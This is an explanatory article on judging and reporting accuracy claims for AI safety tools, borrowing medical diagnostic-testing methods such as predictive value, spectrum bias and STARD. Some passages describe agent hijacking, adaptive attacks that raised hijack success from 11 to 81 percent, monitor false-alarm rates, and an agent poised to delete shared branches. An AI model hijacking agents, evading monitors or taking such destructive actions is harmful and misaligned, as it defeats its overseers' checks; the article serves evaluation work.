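# How to Report What an AI Safety Tool Has Been Shown to Do

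## Safety tools, the claims made for them and the measures used

An AI safety tool is software that detects, blocks or reports unsafe inputs, outputs, actions or files of an AI system. Companies that run chatbots and other AI products build such tools or buy them. Many come with a performance figure, such as 98 percent accuracy or zero percent of attacks getting through. The figure is the core of a validity claim, a statement that a tool does a named job to a stated degree under stated conditions. A buyer who doesn't know the job and the conditions can do very little with the figure. Most of the measures are old, and doctors use them to judge blood tests and scans. Computer security specialists also ask what happens when somebody is trying to beat the test.

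### Kinds of safety tool

A guard model is a classifier, often itself a language model, that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes one that filters what users send to an application and what the application sends back, in Russian and English. A text detector estimates whether a machine wrote a passage: a teacher pastes in an essay and gets back a probability. (The company Workado advertised a detector of this kind as 98 percent accurate.)

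Action classifiers check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and call other programs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the human who would otherwise approve each risky command. For example, a programmer asks the agent to clean up old branches of a project, the agent prepares to delete branches on the shared server, and the classifier blocks the deletion. A monitor reads the record of an agent's work and raises an alert. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests Meta's monitor AlignmentCheck, which gives a language model the user's original request and the steps the agent has taken, then asks it whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. A scanner inspects a model, file or application and lists the problems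 it finds. A simple scanner checks a downloaded model file, before anyone loads it, for instructions that would run code on the user's machine.

### The parts of a validity claim

Suppose a vendor writes that its guardrail catches 95 percent of attacks. To use this claim, a reader needs to know which component the vendor tested, what the tool is for, which cases the test included, where the correct answers came from, who the attacker was, what the 95 percent measures, and how uncertain that figure is.

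The component matters because a product can have several layers. Claude Code's auto mode has one filter for what the agent reads and another for what it does, and a figure for one doesn't measure the two combined. Settings matter too, because they can change a tool's detection rate. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested LLM Guard, a product that screens prompts for attacks, in two modes. In "Sentence" mode it caught more malicious prompts than in "Full" mode, but it also blocked more harmless ones.

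*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* is unusually clear about the model's intended use. Its developers did not validate the model for other languages or evaluate it as a monitor of multi-step agent work, and they describe its verdict as an input to a moderation policy, not the whole decision. These limits matter because performance changes with the task. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning a model writes before answering, and on final responses. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58 percent of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11 percent of safe ones. On written reasoning, the most balanced of the 18 was a different model, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, with corresponding error rates of 13.65 and 15.77 percent.

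The choice of cases can change a result even more. *PGuard* (2026) reports how often several variants of one guard model blocked harmless queries. On two public test sets for needless refusals, the averages ranged from about 6 to 15 percent. On real harmless text traffic they ranged from 3.69 to 5.05 percent, and on traffic that mixes text with other media from 0.11 to 0.60 percent. All of these are valid false-alarm rates for the same family of tools. Medicine uses the term spectrum bias for misleading accuracy that arises when the tested cases differ in kind or difficulty from those in real use.

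The reference standard is the method that supplies the answers treated as true. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, notes that medical writers increasingly prefer this term to "gold standard" because the supposedly definitive test is often open to doubt. The same is true in AI safety. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rated the chatbot's replies to people in distress and agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of ratings. Such disagreement makes any tool's score against these labels less certain. Even when raters agree, their labels may measure something other than the concept in the tool's advertising, which is a problem of construct validity.

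### The two-by-two table

Every test of a yes-or-no tool against a reference standard sorts the cases into four cells.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the case | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Tool passes the case | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly unsafe cases that the tool flags.
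- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of truly safe cases that it passes.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases, the share it gets right.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / all cases, the share that is truly unsafe.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe.

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". The false-negative rate is one minus sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

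A medical example shows how widely measures of the same test can differ. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a screening measure for prostate cancer, with biopsy as the reference standard. Among 2,162 men, the screen gave 489 true positives, 10 false negatives, 1,400 false positives and 263 true negatives. Its sensitivity is 98 percent, but its specificity is 16 percent, its positive predictive value 26 percent and its accuracy, calculated from the same counts, 35 percent. An advertisement for a "98 percent" test would still be true. The figures also depend on the cutoff. Raising it from 0.08 to 0.15 lowers sensitivity to 72 percent and raises specificity to 57 percent. Most safety tools have a similar cutoff, so a vendor can quote high sensitivity from one setting and high specificity from another.

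People often mistake sensitivity for positive predictive value. Trevethan compares this to reasoning from "this is a dog, so it probably has four legs" to "this has four legs, so it is probably a dog". Sensitivity is the share of unsafe cases that a tool flags, but an operator looking at an alert needs to know how likely the flagged case is to be unsafe, which is the positive predictive value.

### When unsafe cases are rare

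For example, a guard model with 95 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity might screen 1,000,000 prompts, of which 0.1 percent are unsafe.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Passed | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The tool catches 950 of the 1,000 unsafe prompts. It also raises 19,980 false alarms, because 2 percent of a very large number is a large number. Only 950 of 20,930 flags are right, about 4.5 percent. The general formula is:

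Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

On a test set that is half unsafe, the same tool would have a positive predictive value of 97.9 percent. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 percent to just under 0.1 percent for half its flags to be correct.

Accuracy does not show any of this. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* explains that accuracy equals sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence), so it nearly equals specificity when unsafe cases are rare. The tool in the example is 98.0 percent accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.9 percent accurate on the same prompts.

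The example is realistic. *Disease Prevalence Matters* describes a coronavirus antibody test with a sensitivity of 87.7 percent and a specificity of 98.0 percent. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, 4.2 percent of its positive results are right. Prevalence can be even lower in AI traffic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, about 2.3 percent and 0.5 percent of the example tool's flags, respectively, would be right.

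In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. They also ran the monitor AlignmentCheck, using an openly available language model, on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for agents. It flagged 90.0 percent of hijacked sessions and 17.3 percent of clean ones. At an attack rate of 2 percent, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be correct. A simpler detector had an AUROC of 0.879 on another benchmark. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it does not depend on prevalence. At the same 2 percent attack rate, the detector's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, was 7.6 percent. It was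 11.7 percent when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all of them were chosen to look suspicious.

Some developers now state the prevalence they assume. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict another model's misconduct, reports precision at a prevalence of 8 percent. No model met its standard of missing at most 25 percent of misconduct cases with at least 70 percent precision. Which of two tools is better can also depend on prevalence. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a single detector of AI-made images has a precision of 57 percent at a prevalence of 1 percent, compared with 13 percent for a combination of detectors that otherwise looked stronger.

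Whether a low positive predictive value is a defect depends on what a flag triggers. If each flag closes a user's account, 19,980 mistakes are intolerable, but if it only triggers a second, more careful check, they may be acceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard system at Anthropic that uses a second check. In one version, the first stage passed about 10 percent of traffic to a stronger classifier.

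In the same line of work, later papers change what a refusal figure refers to when they cite it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that an earlier system raised refusals by 0.38 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant in 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 0.38 percent as that system's refusal rate on production traffic, and compare it with their own system's 0.05 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* then describes the 0.05 percent as refusals "on harmless queries". An increase, a share of all traffic and a share of harmless traffic are three different quantities. They are probably close here, because harmful queries are rare, but none of them measures sensitivity.

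### Uncertainty, and what zero failures can support

A test uses a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the test, would produce ranges containing the true value about 95 percent of the time. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A specificity of 98 percent measured on 1,000 safe prompts has an interval of roughly 97.1 to 98.9 percent. In the million-prompt example, even this narrow interval corresponds to positive predictive values from about 3 to about 8 percent.

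The approximation breaks down when a test finds no failures, because the interval then has zero width. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5 percent or more is very nearly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A guard model that stops all of 100 test attacks may therefore let through up to 3 percent of attacks like them. A vendor needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of "fewer than one in a thousand".

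Abbasi and colleagues apply the same caution to a detector that raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. They report its false-positive rate as at most 0.004 instead of 0, and its precision at a 2 percent attack rate as at least 0.771 instead of 1.

The trials have to be independent, and a hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to one independent trial than to a hundred. The trials also have to resemble a random sample of the cases the claim covers, but attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

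### Threat models

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They treat it as part of the defence because without one nobody can say what would prove the defence wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also asks developers to name the threat actors they considered and the assumptions they made. An attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, is meaningful only for a given threat model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that such rates cannot be compared across different threat models or attacker goals.

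Sensitivity on a fixed test set is an average over the cases in that set, so it doesn't measure resistance to attack, which depends on the worst case an attacker can find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the flaw, but an attacker who finds the failing input can use it every time.

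For this reason they regard tests with ready-made attacks as necessary but of very limited value, and ask for tests with an adaptive attacker, who changes approach in response to the tool. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. An attack from outside the stated threat model does not refute the claim made for the tool, though it may be important evidence about how useful the tool is.

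*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on AgentDojo of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11 percent of cases. Testers then developed new attacks against this model on one group of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the best succeeded in 81 percent of cases. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate, from an average of 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25, across five malicious tasks. Although the model is now old, the tests still show that a success rate can be correct for existing attacks and yet be a very poor forecast for an attacker who develops new ones.

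Average-case figures are still appropriate when nobody is attacking. An agent that deletes the wrong files through a misunderstanding is not searching for gaps in the classifier, so the right measure is the classifier's error rate on a representative sample of such mistakes.

### Reporting well and testing well

A developer might write, "We tried forty prompts of our own, one of us labelled them, nobody attacked the tool, and it made no mistakes." The test is weak, but the report is good because it lets readers see the test's limits. By the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 7 or 8 percent even on similar prompts, and the test doesn't show how the tool would handle attacks. Another firm might spend months having experts attack its tool and publish only "99 percent effective", which leaves a buyer unable to tell whether the test was excellent or poor.

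Medical researchers have had to distinguish the quality of a study's reporting from the quality of the study itself. *Has the quality of reporting improved* explains that sensitivity and specificity vary with the circumstances of a study, so readers need its methods, setting and subjects to judge whether to trust the result and whether it applies to their own patients. *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* objects to using adherence to these checklists as a stand-in for study quality. A complete statement can describe a bad test, but it lets readers find the faults. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, disclose that the attacker in their study does not adapt to the detector and that they completed one of their analysis plans after they knew the results.

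## How medicine reports diagnostic accuracy

One of the first studies of carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that bowel tumours release into the blood, found raised levels in 35 of 36 people (97 percent) with advanced colorectal cancer and much lower levels in people without cancer. Measuring CEA looked like an obvious way to screen the public, but it was far less accurate when researchers tried it on people with early tumours and people with other bowel diseases. *Screening for colorectal cancer* (1981) lists CEA among the screening tests that doctors had abandoned.

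The American physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein used CEA in 1978 to explain how a poor test can get such good results. Citizendium's *Spectrum bias* describes the early CEA samples as coming from the two ends of the disease spectrum, no illness and severe illness, rather than the mild and moderate cases between them. Large tumours release much more antigen than small ones, so the test did best on patients whose cancer was already obvious. The healthy volunteers made it look specific because they had none of the conditions that a doctor might mistake for cancer.

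Later figures are much worse. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* pools the published studies and puts the sensitivity of CEA for colorectal cancer at 53 percent and its specificity at 86 percent. If one in 200 people screened had the cancer, about 2 percent of those who tested positive would have it.

A test set for a guard model can be built the same way. If the unsafe half consists of blunt requests for bomb recipes and the safe half of questions about cake recipes, almost any classifier will separate them. The operator needs to know how the model classifies harder cases, such as a chemistry student asking about oxidisers or a bomber posing as a chemistry student.

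### Spectrum bias, real differences and verification bias

Spectrum bias arises when the patients in a study differ from the patients to whom its results are applied. A test can work better on some patients than on others, and then a different figure for each group is correct. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured silicone breast implants. The scan's measured accuracy was 14 times higher on an odds scale (explained below) in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them. Some writers call this a "spectrum effect", because the high figure is valid for women with symptoms and misleads only when someone applies it to women without them.

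Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, use a more technical distinction. A spectrum effect is any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups, and it counts as spectrum bias only if the likelihood ratios differ too. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), the factor by which the result multiplies the odds of disease. Suppose sensitivity is 80 percent in one group and 40 percent in another, while the false-positive rate is 10 percent in the first and 5 percent in the second. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 8 in both groups, so a positive result is equally informative in each, though a negative result is not. In their data on 1,781 women who had cervical smear tests, age, the study setting and infection with human papillomavirus all affected sensitivity or specificity,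 but not all of them changed the likelihood ratios.

According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rare. The usual formula for positive predictive value holds sensitivity and specificity fixed as prevalence changes, so its result for a new setting is only approximate. Sensitivity also depends on which tests came earlier. A guard model placed behind another filter never receives the crude attacks that filter removes, so its sensitivity to the remaining attacks will probably be lower than its sensitivity on a public test set.

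Researchers can introduce spectrum bias unintentionally when they clean their data. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* demonstrates this by deliberately removing the 241 samples with middling antibody readings on the reference test from a set of 856 blood samples, leaving 615 clear-cut ones. Anyone who builds a test set of prompts and discards those on which the labellers disagreed does much the same thing.

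Verification bias arises when a test's result affects whether, or how, researchers find out the truth about a case. For example, a doctor may send patients with a positive scan for biopsy and send most of the others home. Begg and McNeil (1988) list incomplete verification as a bias in radiology, along with leaving out scans that nobody could interpret.

The effect can be very large. Suppose 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, take a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. In the second column below, doctors verify every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones.

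| | All results verified | All positives, a tenth of negatives verified |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 90 | 90 |
| False negatives | 20 | 2 |
| True negatives | 810 | 81 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80 percent | 97.6 percent |
| Apparent specificity | 90 percent | 47.4 percent |
| Positive predictive value | 47 percent | 47 percent |

Companies that run safety tools are often in the same position as these doctors, because their reviewers look at what the tool flags and rarely at what it passes. Such reviews can give a sound positive predictive value but not a sensitivity, because most of the missed cases are among the passes that no one reviewed.

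### How far study design inflates accuracy

For two decades after Ransohoff and Feinstein, researchers argued about study design mostly from principle. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the effects of design faults in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*. They took 184 studies of 218 tests from meta-analyses, which pool many studies of the same test, and compared studies that had a given design fault with studies of the same test that did not.

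Their measure builds on the diagnostic odds ratio:

Diagnostic odds ratio = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

A test with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and a useless test has a ratio of 1. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the ratio from flawed studies divided by the ratio from sound ones, so a value above 1 means that the flawed studies report higher accuracy.

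A larger analysis followed in 2006, covering 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. It used none of the earlier material and adjusted for several design features at once. The table gives the relative odds ratios from both analyses, with 95 percent confidence intervals where available.

| Design feature | Lijmer and colleagues | 2006 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of sick people and controls | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3), for severe cases and healthy controls |
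| Different reference standards for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6, not significant |
| Reference standard read with knowledge of the test result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | |
| Criteria for the test not described | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) | |
| Study population not described | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) | |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | no average effect | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| Data collected retrospectively | | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
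| Patients chosen because a doctor had ordered the test | | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |

Studies like the CEA study, which compare known patients with a separate control group, show the most inflated accuracy in both. If sensitivity and specificity rose equally, a threefold inflation would make a test with 80 percent of each look like one with about 87 percent. A factor of 4.9 would make it look like 90 percent, halving the apparent error rate.

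The 4.9 deserves less weight because it rests on five studies of two tests, and its confidence interval includes the value for no effect. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire on alcohol abuse. The 1999 figure of 3.0 is more reliable, but its interval is probably too narrow, because the statistical model behind it assumed that a fault has the same effect on every kind of test. Both analyses found inflation, but neither supports a single correction factor for all tests.

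The figure of 0.5 shows an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers guess that patients with obvious disease skip the test and go straight to treatment, while patients with little sign of disease never get a referral. That would leave the harder cases in between, on which the test does worse. A low figure is therefore not always a sign of a bad tool.

Incomplete verification showed no consistent effect in either analysis, even though it caused a distortion of 40 percentage points in the example of the 1,000 patients. This is because both analyses measured the effect with the diagnostic odds ratio, which can stay the same when sensitivity rises and specificity falls. In the example, the ratio is exactly 36 in both columns of the table.

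The inflation factor for guard models may be larger or smaller than the medical one. Suppose a vendor measured 95 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity on a test set of blatant attacks and bland questions, and the inflation were threefold. Correcting for it would lower sensitivity to roughly 92 percent and specificity to roughly 97 percent. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, these small drops would reduce the positive predictive value from 4.5 percent to about 2.6 percent.

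Only one of the 487 studies in the 2006 analysis was free of design faults. The analysis also had to leave out two features, uninterpretable results and patients who dropped out, because fewer than half of the studies reported them.

### STARD 2015

A group of researchers and journal editors first published STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, in 2003 to address missing information of this kind. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain.

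STARD calls the test under evaluation the "index test" and the disease it should detect the "target condition". For a guard model, the index test is the model with its settings, and the target condition is whatever the developer means by "unsafe".

**Intended use.** Under item 3, authors state what the test is for and its role beside other tests. It may replace an existing test, come after one as an add-on, or come before one as triage, to decide who needs the next test. In Anthropic's two-stage guard system, the first classifier does triage. Bossuyt and colleagues added this item in 2015 because readers can't interpret an accuracy figure without knowing the test's intended use.

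**Eligibility and sampling.** Items 6 to 9 cover who could enter the study, how, where and when the researchers found them, and whether they formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. A consecutive series takes every eligible patient in order of arrival. For a safety tool, that would be every prompt an application received in a given week. Prompts that the developers made up themselves are a convenience series, and so are most public benchmarks.

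Two later items address the CEA problem most directly. Item 21a is the distribution of severity among people with the disease, and item 21b is the distribution of other diagnoses among people without it. A guard model's developer could similarly report how many of the unsafe prompts were blunt and how many were disguised, and how many of the safe prompts touched on dangerous subjects.

**Index test and cut-off.** The description of the test should be detailed enough for another team to repeat it (item 10a). Authors should also give the cut-off, explain why they chose it, and say whether they fixed it in advance or found it by exploring the data (item 12a). A team that tries twenty cut-offs on one test set and publishes the best has partly fitted its tool to chance features of that set, so the tool will usually perform worse on a new sample.

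**Reference standard and blinding.** Under items 10b, 11 and 12b, authors give the same detail about the reference standard and say why they chose it if alternatives exist. For some AI tools, no satisfactory standard exists. Under item 13, authors say whether the people who read the test knew the true answers, and whether the people who established the true answers knew the test result. A labeller who sees "blocked: 0.97" next to a prompt will find it harder to call the prompt harmless. If the labeller is a language model that shares blind spots with the tool, the two will agree on the same mistakes, and the tool's score will go up.

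**Flow and indeterminate results.** Since 2015 every report should include a diagram that shows how many cases entered the study, how many dropped out at each step and why (item 19). Authors should also explain how they handled indeterminate results (item 15) and missing ones (item 16). Safety tools produce many of both, because requests time out and language models return text that the surrounding program can't parse. Suppose a tool is tested on 1,000 unsafe prompts and flags 900, passes 50 and crashes on 50. Its sensitivity is 94.7 percent if the developer drops the crashes, 90 percent if a crash lets the prompt through and 95 percent if a crash blocks it. The right figure depends on how the product behaves when the tool fails.

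**Counts and intervals.** Item 23 is the two-by-two table. From its four counts, a reader can compute every other measure, including any the paper omits. Item 24 adds confidence intervals, and item 18 covers the intended sample size and how it was determined.

Three of the remaining items make it harder to present a disappointing result as a success afterwards: stating a hypothesis in advance (item 4), registering the study (item 28) and publishing the protocol (item 29). Item 30 covers funding and the role of the funder, which is clearly relevant when a vendor tests its own product.

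### What STARD-AI added

STARD assumes that the diagnostic test exists before the study begins, but a single paper may describe both the training and the evaluation of an AI system. The system may also have learned from data much like the data used to evaluate it. Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, listed the gaps they saw in STARD 2015. Papers on AI tests described data processing unclearly, used unfamiliar measures, and used "validation" in different senses.

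The STARD-AI team reviewed the literature, held a discussion with patients and members of the public, and surveyed 80 experts, who sent more than 2,500 responses. A larger panel then rated each proposed item on a five-point scale. An item went forward to the final meeting if at least 75 percent of the panel called it important or very important. The team hoped to finish in 2021. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) came out four years later, after the team had consulted more than 240 people. A vote among experts is a reasonable way to decide what readers need, but it is weaker evidence than the measured effects behind some of STARD's design items. Several of the new items have no such measurement yet.

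The guideline has 40 numbered items. Fourteen entries are new and four are changed versions of old ones. The additions that matter most for safety tools concern:

- the data: where they came from, who labelled them and with what expertise, which devices and software captured them, and how the authors processed them;
- the development of the tool, with the sizes of the training, validation and test sets;
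- the intended user and the skill that user needs;
- errors and fairness: any analysis of where the tool fails and whether it fails some groups more than others;
- the match between the test data and the population in which people will use the tool, and the differences between an outside test set and the training data;
- commercial interests, access to data and code, and whether the authors kept the tool's outputs so that others can audit them.

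One changed item, eligibility, now has two levels. Researchers report which patients they excluded and which data they excluded, such as blurred images from patients who otherwise qualified. Under the same rule, a guard-model developer who keeps a conversation but deletes its longest messages would have to disclose both decisions.

*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of a completed STARD-AI checklist. The study tested three AI models on 339 prostate biopsy slides from 185 patients at a private hospital in Erbil, Iraq. For each checklist item, the supplement gives the relevant page, a short quotation or summary, and a verdict. The row on sampling records a consecutive series from 2013 to 2024, and the row on cut-offs defines a positive result as any cancer grade of 1 or more. The rows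 on blinding record that neither the pathologists nor the AI had access to the other's results. The best-balanced model had a sensitivity of 97.1 percent (interval 94.4 to 99.4) and a specificity of 94.5 percent (90.9 to 97.7).

This much detail lets a reader challenge the study. Muhammad Ali and colleagues found their cases by searching the hospital's archive for pathology reports that mentioned prostate cancer. The search would have missed reports on benign biopsies that didn't mention it, so the benign slides may not be typical, although according to the checklist the sample matches the intended population. The team also asked a third pathologist to re-examine slides on which at least two models had been scored as seriously wrong, and he agreed with the AI on most of them. Nobody re-examined the slides on which the AI and the first pathologists agreed. Re-examining only apparent errors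 can remove errors from the AI's record but can't add any, which is a small-scale form of verification bias. The team did keep the re-readings out of its main accuracy figures.

STARD-AI can also be used outside medicine, though some items fit poorly. *AUDIT-AI*, the plan for a study of commercial detectors of AI-written text, maps every item of the guideline to the study. The index test is a set of detectors, the "participants" are scientific papers from 1995 to 2020 and AI-written counterparts, and the intended users are journal editors and people who screen applications. The analysis plan sets the cut-offs, at scores of 25, 50 and 75 percent, before any results exist. For the item on how the developers built and trained the test, *AUDIT-AI* can only report that the vendors do not disclose this and that the study will record the version of each detector. It marks severity of disease as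 not applicable, although text detection has an obvious equivalent in the share of a document that a machine wrote. A study that includes only human papers and AI papers, with none of mixed authorship, has the two-group design that did worst in the table of inflation.

### QUADAS and the judgement of bias

STARD is for authors, while QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is for reviewers deciding which of many studies to trust. Its second version, QUADAS-2, covers four areas: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Surgical Planning in Glaucoma* lists these areas in its appraisal of AI systems for eye disease. In each area, reviewers judge the risk that the study's conduct biased its result. In the first three, they also judge applicability, which is whether the study's patients, test and target condition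 match the reviewers' question.

A study can have a low risk of bias and still not apply to a reader's setting. For example, a careful test of a guard model on a random sample of English customer-service chats might carry little risk of bias, but it would be very weak evidence of how well the model works on a Russian gaming forum.

A clearly reported study can still get a poor QUADAS rating. *Potential of Fecal Carcinoembryonic Antigen for Noninvasive Detection of Colorectal Cancer* reviews studies that measured CEA in stool instead of blood. All of them compared known patients with controls, and because the papers described their designs, the reviewers could rate every study at high risk on patient selection, for both bias and applicability. Of the 151 studies behind the pooled figures for CEA and two other tumour markers, 40 percent were rated high risk on patient selection, and another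 12 percent gave too little detail about exclusions. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, a recent meta-analysis, warns that some studies used healthy controls and others used patients with benign bowel disease. Researchers are still making the mistake that Ransohoff and Feinstein described with CEA nearly half a century ago.

QUADAS ratings are also opinions. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, appraised 263 studies with QUADAS-2 and similar instruments. They report that agreement between raters was 0.788, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.390 on the part they describe as observable. A buyer who sees "low risk of bias" in a review should ask which area the rating covers and how well the raters agreed.

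### The box-ticking objection

Critics say that authors fill in checklists to please an editor and change nothing else. The prostate study gives this criticism some support. Every applicable item in its table is marked "Satisfied", although "Partially satisfied" was an option. For the item on the end user and the expertise that user needs, the evidence is a remark that AI could support health services with too few pathologists. For the item on errors and fairness, the evidence is the study's aim of testing an under-represented population, which is admirable but is not an analysis of errors.

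*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a study of a diagnostic system that works from sound, has nine blank entries, including those for sample size, error analysis, registration, funding and access to data. The blanks look worse than a column of "Satisfied", but a reader learns more from them.

The first version of STARD improved reporting only slightly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found an average gain of 1.4 items per study after 2003 (interval 0.7 to 2.2). They call the situation "far from optimal" and admit that a list alone will not fix it.

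Enforcement seems to help more. The journal *Radiology* had endorsed STARD from the start, and in 2016 it made reporting checklists compulsory. *Has the quality of reporting improved* compares 39 of its articles from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The share that stated whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 56 to 93 percent, and the share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31 to 59 percent. The share that gave the setting and dates rose only from 56 to 63 percent. The sample is small and includes no comparison journal, so a general improvement in reporting may account for part of the change. Disclosing the use of a convenience sample also doesn't make the sample more representative.

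When nobody enforces the list, papers leave out about a third of its items. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 studies of emergency ultrasound, which reported 19.7 of the 30 items on average. Only five of the 74 mentioned following STARD. The two raters agreed only moderately on whether a paper had reported an item, so these scores are somewhat uncertain.

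Reviewed studies of medical AI show similar levels of adherence to related checklists for other kinds of study. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI that recognises standard views in pregnancy scans. Median adherence was 71 percent for CLAIM, which covers AI in medical imaging, and 64 percent for TRIPOD+AI, which covers prediction models. It was 41 percent for DECIDE-AI, which covers early tests in clinics and applied to only 16 of the studies.

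An average can hide which items are missing. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* gives item-by-item figures for CONSORT-AI, the checklist for randomised trials of AI. Nearly 99 percent of the trial reports stated the intended use in the title or abstract. About 36 percent analysed the system's errors, 34 percent fully described how people interacted with it, and none fully explained how they dealt with poor-quality input. Authors report items that need only a phrase much more often than items that would take extra work or might bring bad news. For a safety tool, the error analysis is often the most useful part of the report.

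Similarly, only 35 percent of the fetal ultrasound studies tested their model on data from a hospital that had not supplied training data. In those that did, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. A study can score well on a checklist without running this test, which would have lowered its reported accuracy.

*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that STARD-AI's length may discourage its use and that the technology may change faster than the checklist. A software company not bound by a journal's rules is unlikely to fill in 40 items voluntarily. The evidence favours a shorter list, with an outsider checking the answers.

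### A disease does not study the test

The medical rules apply with very little change when users aren't trying to fool the tool, as is the case for most people who mention suicide to a chatbot. A developer can draw a consecutive sample of conversations, have clinicians label them without seeing the tool's output, and publish the four counts.

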